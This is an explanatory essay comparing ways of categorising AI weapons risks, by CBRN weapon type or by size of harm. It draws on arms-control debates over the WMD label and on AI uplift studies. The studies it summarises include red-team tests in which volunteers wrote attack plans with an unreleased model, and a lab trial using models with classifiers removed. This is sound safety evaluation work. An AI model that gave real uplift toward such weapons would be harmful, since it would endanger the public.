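# Sorting AI weapons risks by weapon type or by size of harm

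## Two ways to sort weapons risks from AI

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test whether those systems could help someone make a weapon. Most of them group these risks into one category, CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The category includes both a dirty bomb, which is a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material and might kill a handful of people, and an engineered contagious pathogen, which might kill millions.

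According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone, and the explosive would do more harm than the radioactive material. An attack could still cause many deaths indirectly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported on two studies in which Sandia National Laboratories found that a large device would cause no immediate deaths from radiation but about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. By contrast, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risk, warned that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could cause millions of deaths.

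AI weapons risks can be sorted by the physical type of weapon, also called "modality", or by size of harm, meaning how many people an event kills or injures and how much damage it does. The choice has practical consequences because developers and lawmakers attach duties to the groups they define.

### The four weapon types

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a chemical weapon in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as a chemical used to cause death or harm through its toxic properties. Chlorine and sarin are examples. The poison may linger on skin, clothing or soil, but it does not multiply, so it harms only the people it reaches.

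The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines biological weapons as those that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm humans, animals or plants. Whether the harm spreads further depends on the agent, so this weapon type has to be divided.

A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, such as ricin from castor beans. It acts on the body like other poisons and does not spread from one victim to the next. The OPCW counts toxins as both chemical and biological weapons, so even sorting by weapon type has an overlap.

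Non-contagious agents are living organisms that infect people who breathe them in or swallow them but do not spread from them to others. Inhaled anthrax is the usual example. The National Academies (2004), in a fact sheet written with the US Department of Homeland Security, warn against confusing infectious agents, which need few particles to make a person ill, with contagious agents, which pass from person to person. Tularemia, a bacterial disease, is highly infectious but not contagious.

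Contagious agents, such as the smallpox virus, spread between people, so the number of victims does not depend only on how much of the agent the attacker released. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, uses the same division into toxins, non-contagious agents and contagious agents, and adds genetically engineered agents as a further possibility.

Radiological weapons harm people through ionising radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. The dirty bomb is the best-known kind, but an attacker could also spray radioactive material or spread it by hand, as Argonne National Laboratory's *Radiological Dispersal Device* (2005) points out. Wind and water can carry the material, and its radiation weakens as it becomes more diluted.

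Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and they kill by blast, heat and radiation. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, can drift many miles downwind and then decays. According to the NRC, a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb, though the acronym CBRN lists radiological and nuclear weapons side by side.

Only the biological type includes weapons whose harm reproduces itself, and many biological weapons lack this property. Diplomats and lawyers use an older label, weapons of mass destruction (WMD), for roughly the same four types, but the NRC does not apply it to dirty bombs.

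### Three classes of harm

People who prefer to sort by size of harm commonly use three classes. A mass-casualty event, such as the release of a nerve agent in a crowded station or of anthrax from a sprayer, kills or injures many people in one place and does not spread by itself. A pandemic-class event comes from an agent that passes from person to person and could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A mass-disruption event causes few deaths but large economic or social damage. Dirty bombs usually belong in this class, and so does an attack on livestock with foot-and-mouth disease, since the National Academies expect attacks on agriculture to do mainly economic damage.

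The distinction between mass-casualty and pandemic-class events has some support outside AI policy. *Biological Agents*, an entry in the hazard catalogue of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), separates agents that can kill many people quickly from agents capable of secondary transmission, which can lead to epidemics. There is less historical evidence for the pandemic class. Benedict (2023), in *Biological and chemical warfare*, observed that the destructive effects of biological and chemical attacks had so far stayed local, but cited advances in synthetic biology and genetic engineering as reasons for concern about the future. A deliberate pandemic is a projection, so a class based on it depends on estimates of what an agent could do.

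All three are working definitions with no agreed numeric boundaries. Usage of the word "catastrophic", for example, varies widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites state laws in California and New York under which a catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for harm such as severe disruption of the global order or several million fatalities, which is tens of thousands of times the states' casualty threshold.

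Whether a threshold counts casualties or deaths also matters. Casualties include the injured, who vastly outnumber the dead for some weapons. The OPCW notes that blister agents such as mustard gas cause many casualties, but only a small percentage of them are deaths. A threshold of 100 casualties would therefore include some events that a threshold of 100 deaths would leave out.

The classes also depend on more than size. A pandemic-class event involves contagion by definition, and a nuclear explosion in a large city counts as a mass-casualty event however many people it kills. A strict ranking by magnitude would require another class or numerical boundaries between the classes.

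### Risk, uplift and capability thresholds

Risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it does. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the combination as a product:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

The expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. As an invented example, suppose that attackers make two attempts a year with a chemical weapon, that one in four succeeds, and that a success kills 10 people. The expected harm is 2 × 0.25 × 10, or 5 deaths a year. Now suppose that someone tries to release a contagious agent once in twenty years, that one in 10,000 such attempts succeeds, and that a success kills a million people. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, also 5 deaths a year. Sorting by size of harm differs from sorting by risk because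 it uses only h, so it would put these two dangers far apart even though their expected harm is the same.

Uplift is the extra ability that an AI system gives someone. In the formula, it is the part of the harm that would not occur if the system did not exist, and it can come through more attempts, a better chance of success or a worse outcome. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which in weapons testing is usually what a person could find with public tools such as a search engine.

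In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in this way for all four weapon types. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had people with little relevant training write attack plans, some with only the internet and some with help from an unreleased AI model. Specialists who did not know which plans had AI help then graded them. Every scenario aimed at 100 or more casualties, whatever the weapon. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings comparable to an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

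That result covers one model before release, and it concerns plans on paper, which are a long way from working weapons. It still matters for the choice between groupings, because the only weapon type for which the team confirmed uplift is one that the NRC says would cause little direct loss of life. The weapons AI helps with most may therefore not be the ones that could do the most harm.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards once a system reaches it. These might be filters on the system's answers, limits on who may use it, or better protection against theft of the model. Developers set thresholds on ability because they can test it before release, while harm appears only afterwards. Any threshold therefore rests on an assumption, written down or not, about how much harm a given ability would lead to.

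### What a category is for

Categories of weapons risk serve four purposes in AI safety, and a grouping can serve one well and another poorly.

One purpose of sorting these risks is to help developers choose what to test, and sorting by weapon type does this well. Chemistry questions need chemists to write and mark them, and a radiological plan involves different materials and steps from a biological one. Gupta and colleagues had to set separate entry requirements for their volunteers in each of the four fields. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its 2023 categories, saying they let the company bring in specialists and tune a model to one field to see the worst it could do. Among labels based on size of harm, "pandemic-class" usefully points testers to contagious agents, but "mass-casualty" leaves them to cover chemistry, microbiology and nuclear physics all at once.

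Categories also help in setting thresholds for how much ability is too much. Sorting by size of harm seems better for this, at least at first. The same level of help with a chlorine release and with a new contagious virus creates different levels of danger, but a single CBRN threshold worded the same way for both treats them alike unless its drafters add something about scale.

Safeguards also need to be sized to the risk, because they cost money and keep legitimate researchers from getting answers. US agencies already disagree about how to do this for dirty bombs. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration and an office of the Department of Homeland Security give primary weight to the socioeconomic damage a dirty bomb can cause, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts certain deaths and health effects. The first two have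 designed programmes to secure radioactive materials that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it would continue to treat prompt fatalities and direct health effects from radiation as the primary consequences of concern. All three agencies agree that the weapon is radiological, but they still disagree about how well to guard the material.

Reports also need to be comparable across companies and countries. Anterola and colleagues object that developers' thresholds differ in scope and wording and often rest on private tests, so outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed one. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. The four weapon types give everyone a shared vocabulary, but two companies can both report on "CBRN" and mean quite different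 levels of danger. A shared scale of harm would be more exact if everyone estimated harm in the same way, but at present they do not.

The choice between sorting by weapon type and sorting by size of harm matters because the same category usually has to guide tests, trigger safeguards and appear in the public report. A grouping that suits laboratory testing may therefore put the threshold for safeguards in the wrong place. If each category served only one purpose, the dispute would be mostly about wording.

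### Where the two views part

If each weapon type caused its own narrow range of harm, the type would be a fair guide to the size of the harm, and there would be little reason to sort by size instead. The type is less informative when harm varies widely within it, as the gap between ricin and smallpox suggests it does for biological weapons.

The two sides also give different weight to very rare, very large events. When a few such events account for most of the total harm, the average over past attacks is a poor guide, which is one reason to base thresholds on the worst outcomes. Skeptics can answer that these outcomes are the hardest to estimate, so thresholds based on them would also rest on guesswork.

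The two sides also disagree about what anyone can know before an attack. A tester can observe whether a model corrects a mistake in a laboratory procedure, but the number of deaths in an attack also depends on weather, crowding, medical care and officials' decisions. In a Sandia National Laboratories scenario for a dirty bomb in lower Manhattan, 195,000 people leave their homes because the analysts applied a US relocation guideline that is not law. The analysts warn that an evacuation of that size could itself cause a significant number of deaths. Anterola and colleagues, who favour expected harm as the common measure, found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold. Defenders of sorting by weapon type can fairly cite that finding, though it does not make the size of an attack any less important.

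Finally, sorting by size of harm makes it hard to avoid converting between deaths and money. Somebody has to decide whether the $30 billion of damage that the Sandia studies attribute to a large dirty bomb ranks above or below a nerve-agent attack that kills sixty people, a decision that can wait when sorting by weapon type. Anterola and colleagues count cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties, partly to avoid a conversion rate that people would dispute.

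## The weapons-of-mass-destruction category and its critics

Arms-control officials had to choose between sorting weapons by type and by size of harm long before AI developers did. Their main category, weapons of mass destruction (WMD), is named for the size of the harm, but most definitions list weapon types. Critics have argued since at least the 1990s that this mismatch misleads governments, and part of their argument applies to the CBRN category in AI policy.

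### From a United Nations definition to a criminal charge

The phrase "mass destruction" had appeared in official documents by November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons "and all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011) traces the definition of weapons of mass destruction to 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments wanted to mark off the weapons outside its remit. The commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb "or other weapons mentioned above". On a literal reading, a new weapon would qualify even if it were only as destructive as a lethal chemical weapon.

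Two later treaties use the phrase without defining it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids putting them on the ocean floor. Seth Carus of the National Defense University, a US military university, argues that the negotiators relied on the 1948 definition. Enemark replies that its drafters left it open-ended on purpose, so nobody can be sure that the treaties cover chemical or biological weapons. The main disarmament treaties avoid the problem by dealing with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons separately. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, uses the phrase once in its preamble and then names the three types.

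Until around the 1991 Gulf War, people who used the term "weapons of mass destruction" almost always meant nuclear weapons, as President Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis. By 1989, though, President George H. W. Bush seems to have been thinking mainly of chemical weapons. President Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy used the term 31 times.

The US military meanwhile needed a name for the hazards its troops might face. It long used NBC, for nuclear, biological and chemical, and in the 2000s moved to CBRN, which adds radiological weapons. A soldier needs a mask whether a gas shell could kill ten people or a thousand, so a label based on type suits this purpose. The Pentagon also kept "WMD", with a narrower meaning. *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem*, by the US Army major Franklin (2019), quotes a Pentagon definition that covers only CBRN weapons "capable of a high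 order of destruction or causing mass casualties".

American criminal law uses the term far more broadly. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2012) makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction and defines the term in four parts. Three cover toxic chemicals, biological agents and toxins, and dangerous radiation. The other covers any "destructive device", which the code defines elsewhere to include ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. No part of the definition requires the weapon to be able to harm many people. The amount of harm affects only the sentence, and a single death is enough to allow the death penalty.

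Prosecutors applied this law to the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013. Two pressure-cooker bombs sprayed shrapnel into the crowd at the finish line, killing three people and wounding more than 180, according to *Boston Marathon bombing suspect charged* (Lavoie and Peoples, 2013). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013) put the number of injured at more than 200 and announced that Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, 19, had been charged with using a weapon of mass destruction. A grand jury later indicted him on 30 counts, using the WMD label for the bombs but not for the gun he allegedly used to kill a police officer (U.S. Department of Justice, *Federal Grand Jury Returns 30-Count Indictment Related To Boston Marathon Explosions*).

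Arms-control specialists objected to the label. In Inter Press Service's *U.S. Accused of Politicising Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Natalie Goldring of Georgetown University called it a political statement that made "no sense from a substantive perspective". Her complaint is fair by ordinary usage, but the charge fitted the statute. The attack's size also depends on what one counts. It killed three people, far fewer than a nuclear weapon could, but its total casualties passed the threshold of 100 that Gupta and colleagues set for the weapons scenarios in their AI tests.

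### Definitions by type, by effect and by both

In a 2006 survey for the National Defense University, Carus found more than 40 definitions of WMD. Enemark reports that almost all of them fall into five groups:

1. nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
2. CBRN weapons;
3. CBRN weapons and high explosives, often shortened to CBRNE;
4. CBRNE weapons and other means of causing massive disruption, such as cyberattacks;
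5. weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people, whatever their type.

Groups 1 to 3 are defined by weapon type, and group 5 by effect. Group 4 combines the two, with a list of weapon types followed by anything else disruptive enough.

Mixed definitions can require a weapon to meet either criterion or both. The 1948 definition admits a weapon if it is on the list or comparably destructive. The Pentagon's definition requires a weapon to be both on the list and highly destructive. Similarly, the glossary of a 2004 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report on Iraq's weapons excluded single chemical or biological artillery rounds because they could do only limited damage. The table applies these definitions to one artillery shell filled with nerve gas and to the Boston bombs.

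| Definition | Weapons named | Test of size | One nerve-gas shell | Boston bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission, 1948 | Atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical, lethal biological | Only for new weapons | Included | Excluded |
| US criminal code | Destructive devices, chemical, biological, radiation | None | Included | Included |
| Pentagon, quoted in 2019 | CBRN | High order of destruction or mass casualties | Depends on how many it could harm | Excluded |
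| CIA report, 2004 | Chemical and biological, in the passage on size | Must be "of a certain size" | Excluded | Not addressed |

### The critics' argument

The main argument against the category is that its weapons differ in lethality, in how hard they are to make, and in how well people can protect themselves. Critics say a single label makes these differences easy to miss, so governments adopt policies that suit one weapon and not another. The physicist Panofsky set out this argument in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998). Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a short version of it in 2005, and Enemark developed it at greatest length.

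All three critics rank nuclear weapons as the most lethal. Panofsky judged chemical weapons many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons of the same weight, and suggested calling them "weapons of terror" instead. The critics agree less about biological weapons. Panofsky thought that a well-dispersed agent could in principle rival a nuclear weapon of the same weight, though nobody had demonstrated this. Enemark considered consequences on a nuclear scale highly unlikely. He also criticized a much-cited 1993 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to the US Congress, that ranked biological weapons above nuclear ones by weight under ideal conditions. The office itself had described its assumptions as "somewhat arbitrary". The critics have a strong case for separating chemical from nuclear weapons, but their case on biological weapons is weaker because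 the few attacks on record tell us little about contagious agents that no attacker has released.

The weapons also differ in how hard they are to make. Cirincione (2005) writes in *The End of “WMD”* that chemical weapons are easy to manufacture and nuclear weapons are difficult to produce. Most medical laboratories could make biological agents, but turning those agents into effective weapons is very hard. Panofsky added that terrorists could hardly build a nuclear weapon without a state's help, whereas the science behind chemical and biological weapons is widely known.

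The weapons also differ in how well people can be protected from them. Masks and protective clothing work against both chemical and biological agents, and vaccines can help if the defender knows which strain to expect. Panofsky contrasted nuclear weapons with the bombers of the Second World War, when British air defences shot down about one attacking aircraft in ten. After ten raids, a German unit would have had 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of its aircraft left. Such losses wore down the attacker while London survived. Against nuclear weapons, even a defence that stopped nine warheads in ten would fail, since one large warhead could destroy most of the city.

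The critics' evidence that the label obscures all this comes mainly from official and think-tank prose. Enemark cites a 2009 report card in which the Partnership for a Secure America, a US think tank, called a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon in terrorist hands the single greatest threat to the country. A reader could easily conclude that the three are equally dangerous. The example shows that the wording is loose, but not that officials who use such wording are confused.

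Enemark looks for the resulting policy mistakes in deterrence, defence and non-proliferation. In deterrence, the shared label makes it easier to threaten nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. In 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned Iraq of a response by "all possible means", and India adopted an explicit threat of this kind in 2003. Panofsky objected that such threats give chemical and biological weapons the status of "poor man's nuclear weapons" and enlarge the role of nuclear arms, a role the United States had promised to reduce. The label can also be used in bargaining. In 2004 President Bashar Assad offered to destroy Syria's chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal, a trade that sounds more balanced if all these weapons are called WMD.

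On defence, Enemark argues that military units trained for "WMD response" are really useful only after a chemical attack. They cannot undo a nuclear explosion, and doctors and nurses would probably be the first to notice a secret biological attack. When members of the Rajneesh cult put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon in 1984, investigators took more than a year to connect the outbreak to the cult. On non-proliferation, he criticises the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort from 2003 to intercept weapons materials in transit. Interception suits rare nuclear materials, but pathogens occur in nature and in many laboratories, and biological know-how can spread without any shipment to intercept.

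These examples show that one policy can fit several weapons badly, but the label may not have caused the poor fit, since governments also had strategic reasons to keep nuclear threats vague or to search ships.

### Iraq as a test

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the critics' most important example, and the label shaped the public case for war. US officials cited Saddam Hussein's 1988 chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja as evidence that he was willing to use WMD, but the attack showed nothing about whether he would use nuclear or biological weapons. Panofsky had already noticed Clinton's officials making the same argument during the 1998 Iraq crisis.

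Iraq was also much more likely to have some types of weapon than others. Cirincione wrote that Iraq might still have shells filled with anthrax but was highly unlikely to have nuclear bombs. Bremer Mærli (2003), writing as the war approached, noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency had neutralised Iraq's nuclear programme by December 1998. A 2004 Carnegie report, which Enemark quotes, concluded that merging the threats had "distorted the cost-benefit analysis of the war". Members of Congress and the UN Security Council debated whether to remove "the WMD threat" without settling which weapon they meant. Enemark argues that a more accurate description would have made the invasion harder to justify, and so less likely.

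The "WMD" label may not have made the difference. In October 2002 President George W. Bush warned that final proof might come as a "mushroom cloud", an image that suggested a nuclear danger without the need for an ambiguous acronym. On the eve of the invasion he listed chemical, biological or "one day" nuclear weapons separately, but still attached one death toll, of thousands or hundreds of thousands, to all of them. Replacing "WMD" with a list of weapon types would not have corrected that sentence, which needed a separate estimate of harm for each type and the odds that Iraq had it.

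*In Defense of ‘WMD’*, an essay by the drone and weapons policy consultant Zachary Kallenborn in the online magazine War on the Rocks, offers other evidence against the Iraq argument. Kallenborn cites a 2012 Washington Post poll on Syria's civil war, in which 17 percent of respondents favoured US military intervention. Support rose to 63 percent if Syria used chemical weapons on civilians, and to 70 percent if it lost control of its stockpile. He infers that chemical weapons can move the public towards war even when people don't confuse them with nuclear weapons.

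The poll weakens the critics' argument but does not refute it. Respondents may have reacted strongly to chemical weapons because politicians had spent two decades grouping them with nuclear ones. The 63 percent figure also concerns the use of chemical weapons, while the dispute in 2003 was over whether Iraq possessed them. In the Iraq case, the label seems to have made a weak argument easier to present. But the intelligence was also faulty, and invaders who had asked only about chemical and biological weapons would still have searched for stockpiles that were not there.

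### The case for keeping the category

One moral argument for a common category is that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are hard to aim only at soldiers, and the rules of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. If experts keep saying that chemical weapons are not really weapons of mass destruction, governments might come to see their use as more acceptable. Enemark answers that people object to poisoning and infection because of how the victims die, whatever their number. The Syrian poll supports this, since respondents reacted strongly to chemical weapons in particular. If he is right, the taboo depends on weapon type and would remain even if people stopped using the phrase "mass destruction".

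Treaties provide another argument for the category. Kallenborn calls the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful in the history of arms control. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the main treaty on each type, but none has joined the treaty banning landmines. It is hard to credit the shared label with this success, because states negotiated the treaties separately for each weapon type. Panofsky regarded chemical weapons as relatively ineffective in war, and that ineffectiveness may have made them easier for great powers to give up.

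The case for shared response forces is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Responders need masks and protective clothing against both chemical and biological agents, so it makes sense for one unit to train for both, but little of that equipment helps against a nuclear blast.

Kallenborn's most distinctive argument is that "CBRN" gives no guidance about new weapons because it lists types of weapons without stating what they have in common. The phrase "mass destruction" does provide a criterion, and he applies it to swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets. Such swarms could kill on a large scale and cannot reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. If they count as weapons of mass destruction, the Outer Space and Seabed treaties already restrict where states may put them.

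He also argues that the alternatives hide differences in scale at least as badly. "CBRN" includes radiological weapons, which he thinks mostly cause disruption, and a purely physical definition groups an acid attack by one person with a state's chemical arsenal. This is a good reply to critics who would replace "WMD" with a list, as Enemark proposes for treaties. Enemark himself says that the harm from biological weapons is highly variable, and writing "biological" instead of "WMD" does not show that variation.

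Kallenborn's rule has a weakness that any threshold based on harm would share. His baseline is a swarm of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, and he admits that the number is arbitrary until someone models what swarms can do. He also concedes that a treaty limit of 1,000 drones might lead an adversary to build a swarm of 999.

### What carries over to AI

Of the critics' points, the one about difficulty applies most directly to AI. AI systems supply knowledge, which is a bigger obstacle for some weapons than for others. Enemark wrote that the spread of biological weapons technology depends overwhelmingly on what individual scientists know and do. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials that no chatbot can provide. The same quality of technical advice could therefore raise the chance of a successful attack more for some weapons than for others. Cirincione's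 distinction between making a biological agent and turning it into a weapon matters for the same reason. A model that helps only with the easy step provides less uplift than one that helps with the hard step, even though both help with a "biological weapon".

The warning about a single label also applies, though mainly to thresholds and public announcements. Developers who test each weapon type separately already have the detail the critics wanted, but they lose it if they combine the results into one CBRN threshold. If a model crossed such a threshold because it helped with dirty bombs, and the company announced only that the threshold had been crossed, readers might reasonably think of a pandemic. Similarly, describing a chemical attack as "willingness to use WMD" made it seem like evidence about nuclear intentions. Naming the weapon type would prevent that confusion but would not tell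 readers how many people the attack could harm.

The critics' ranking of the weapons needs care because it applies largely to war between states. Panofsky put nuclear weapons far ahead of the others in general, but he reversed the order for terrorism. He thought nuclear terrorism unlikely, and called chemical and particularly biological weapons a clear danger in terrorist hands. This second ranking depends on who the attacker is as well as on how much damage the weapon can do, so it is the relevant one for a developer worried about individuals or small groups misusing a chatbot.

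The arguments about nuclear retaliation, bargaining between Syria and Israel, and the status that a weapon gives a government have no close counterpart in a company's decision about when to restrict a model. The moral taboo gives a company good reason to refuse help with any poison attack, however small, but does not help the company decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

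The case for shared response forces has a counterpart in AI. Protecting a model against theft requires the same measures whichever weapon the thief has in mind, so developers can reasonably keep a common category for security. Filters on the model's answers, however, must vary by weapon, since they have to recognise chemistry in one case and virology in another.

Kallenborn's argument for an open-ended category is also relevant because AI may enable serious harm by means the acronym leaves out, such as cyberattacks, which Carus had already found in some definitions of WMD. Adding a clause for anything "comparably harmful" would close the gap only if it named a benchmark. Under the 1948 definition, a new weapon could qualify by matching either an atomic bomb or a lethal chemical weapon, and that range is too wide for a developer to set a usable threshold.

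## The case for grouping by weapon type

A developer may define the danger it wants to prevent by its size, but its testers must ask a model specific questions, and most testers organise these by weapon type. Meta's safety framework, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes the company wants to avoid. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies that framework to one model and addresses two such outcomes, both chemical or biological. Its tests measure how much biology the model knows and how well it designs and troubleshoots experiments. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues set a general minimum of 100 casualties for their uplift study, then wrote separate scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

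Testers measure abilities in specific subjects, such as toxicology or virology. People who prefer to sort by weapon type build on this point with four arguments about what models can help with, who holds the relevant knowledge, how the law divides weapons, and how filters work.

### What a model can help with

The steps to an attack differ by weapon type, so a model can help at different points. For chemical and biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues asked volunteers to plan how they would obtain materials, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon, release it and protect themselves. The radiological plans had no separate weaponisation step. In the nuclear scenario, volunteers played a black-market dealer who had to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it across a border. The dealer had $75,000, while the attackers in the other three scenarios had $7,500. Because the task was smuggling,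 the nuclear scenario had no casualty target, although the study set a general minimum number of casualties.

The table shows how often specialists judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's, and how likely they thought the volunteers' model-assisted plans were to succeed.

| Weapon type | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of the intended mass casualties | Material uplift confirmed |
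|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not rated | No |

The model's chemical and radiological instruction was rated expert-level about equally often, but only the radiological plans met the team's test for material uplift. To pass, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both when volunteers wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Expert-sounding help may have added little where public sources already provided it.

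The researchers concluded that each weapon type needs its own evaluation. Their data support that, though a threshold this high can miss real but smaller effects. They also chose the agent for each scenario, and another biological agent might have produced a different result. The study is therefore better evidence that uplift varies between tasks than that each weapon type has a typical level of uplift.

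### Expertise, secrecy and law

Scientific expertise follows weapon type fairly closely. Gupta and colleagues recruited 46 technical experts, 11 or 12 for each type, and looked for doctorates or weapons experience in the matching field. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, because the two fields share a knowledge base. Another 32 experts, who knew about terrorism, organised crime or policing, worked across all four types. A company that sorted its tests by size of harm would still need scientists from each of these fields.

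Secrecy rules also differ by weapon type. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data, which only people with the right clearance may see. A private company therefore cannot write a proper marking scheme for questions on nuclear design without the government's help. Biology has no such blanket rule. Scientists publish most of their research, and the people who write sensitive test questions decide who sees them. A test category that combined nuclear weapons with nerve agents would have to follow the nuclear secrecy rules throughout or be split in two.

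Governments already divide treaties and export controls by weapon type, which gives developers ready-made definitions and lists. They coordinate export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods and the Australia Group for chemical and biological ones. A developer can check these lists to see whether a user is asking about a controlled item. Gupta and colleagues took their definition of chemical weapons from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but for radiological weapons they had to rely on a 1979 US-Soviet proposal for a treaty that governments never concluded.

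The law does not divide as neatly by weapon type as this argument implies. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Australia Group also handles the two together. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and how much peaceful industry uses them. The legal precedent therefore favours sorting by type first and by danger within each type, which leaves some room for size of harm.

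### Filters and subject categories

A filter that screens a model's answers can detect their subject much more easily than the number of people they could help someone harm. A question about handling a toxic chemical looks much the same whether the person asking could hurt one worker or a whole crowd. After Gupta and colleagues found uplift for radiological weapons, Amazon trained the model on examples of such misuse and updated its content filter. When Amazon retested the model by the same criteria, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Amazon ran this retest itself, but the example shows why engineers want results by subject. If the finding had been only "mass-casualty uplift", they would have had to work out which subject to fix.

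Size of harm can still determine how strict a filter should be. A developer might tolerate many wrongly refused questions about contagious viruses but very few about industrial chemicals.

### From a test score to casualties

Testing by weapon type is practical, but setting a threshold is harder, because converting a test score into a number of casualties requires several estimates. Someone has to judge whether a high score means the model would really help a user, whether that help would make an attack more likely to succeed, how many people would attempt one, and how many others they would hurt.

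A model's ability to answer questions is the easiest part to measure. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, a leading model scored about 52 percent in April 2026, compared with about 22 percent for human experts, according to figures Anterola and colleagues collected. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 35 percent. If scores translated directly into help, beginners with such a model should do much better in a laboratory than those without one.

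*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the science. Both groups attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a benign virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

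The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to a rate more than two and a half times as high.

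There were some signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. More people in the group with models also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

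The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models look unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, and models released since then are stronger.

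Even a clear result would have been of almost no use for estimating casualties. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the steps separately rather than as one project. Nobody handled a dangerous agent or planned a release. The trial therefore measured part of the chance of success, but not the number of attempts or the harm from each one. A harmless virus and a lethal one can require much the same laboratory skills, so the same completion rate could be consistent with no deaths or with millions.

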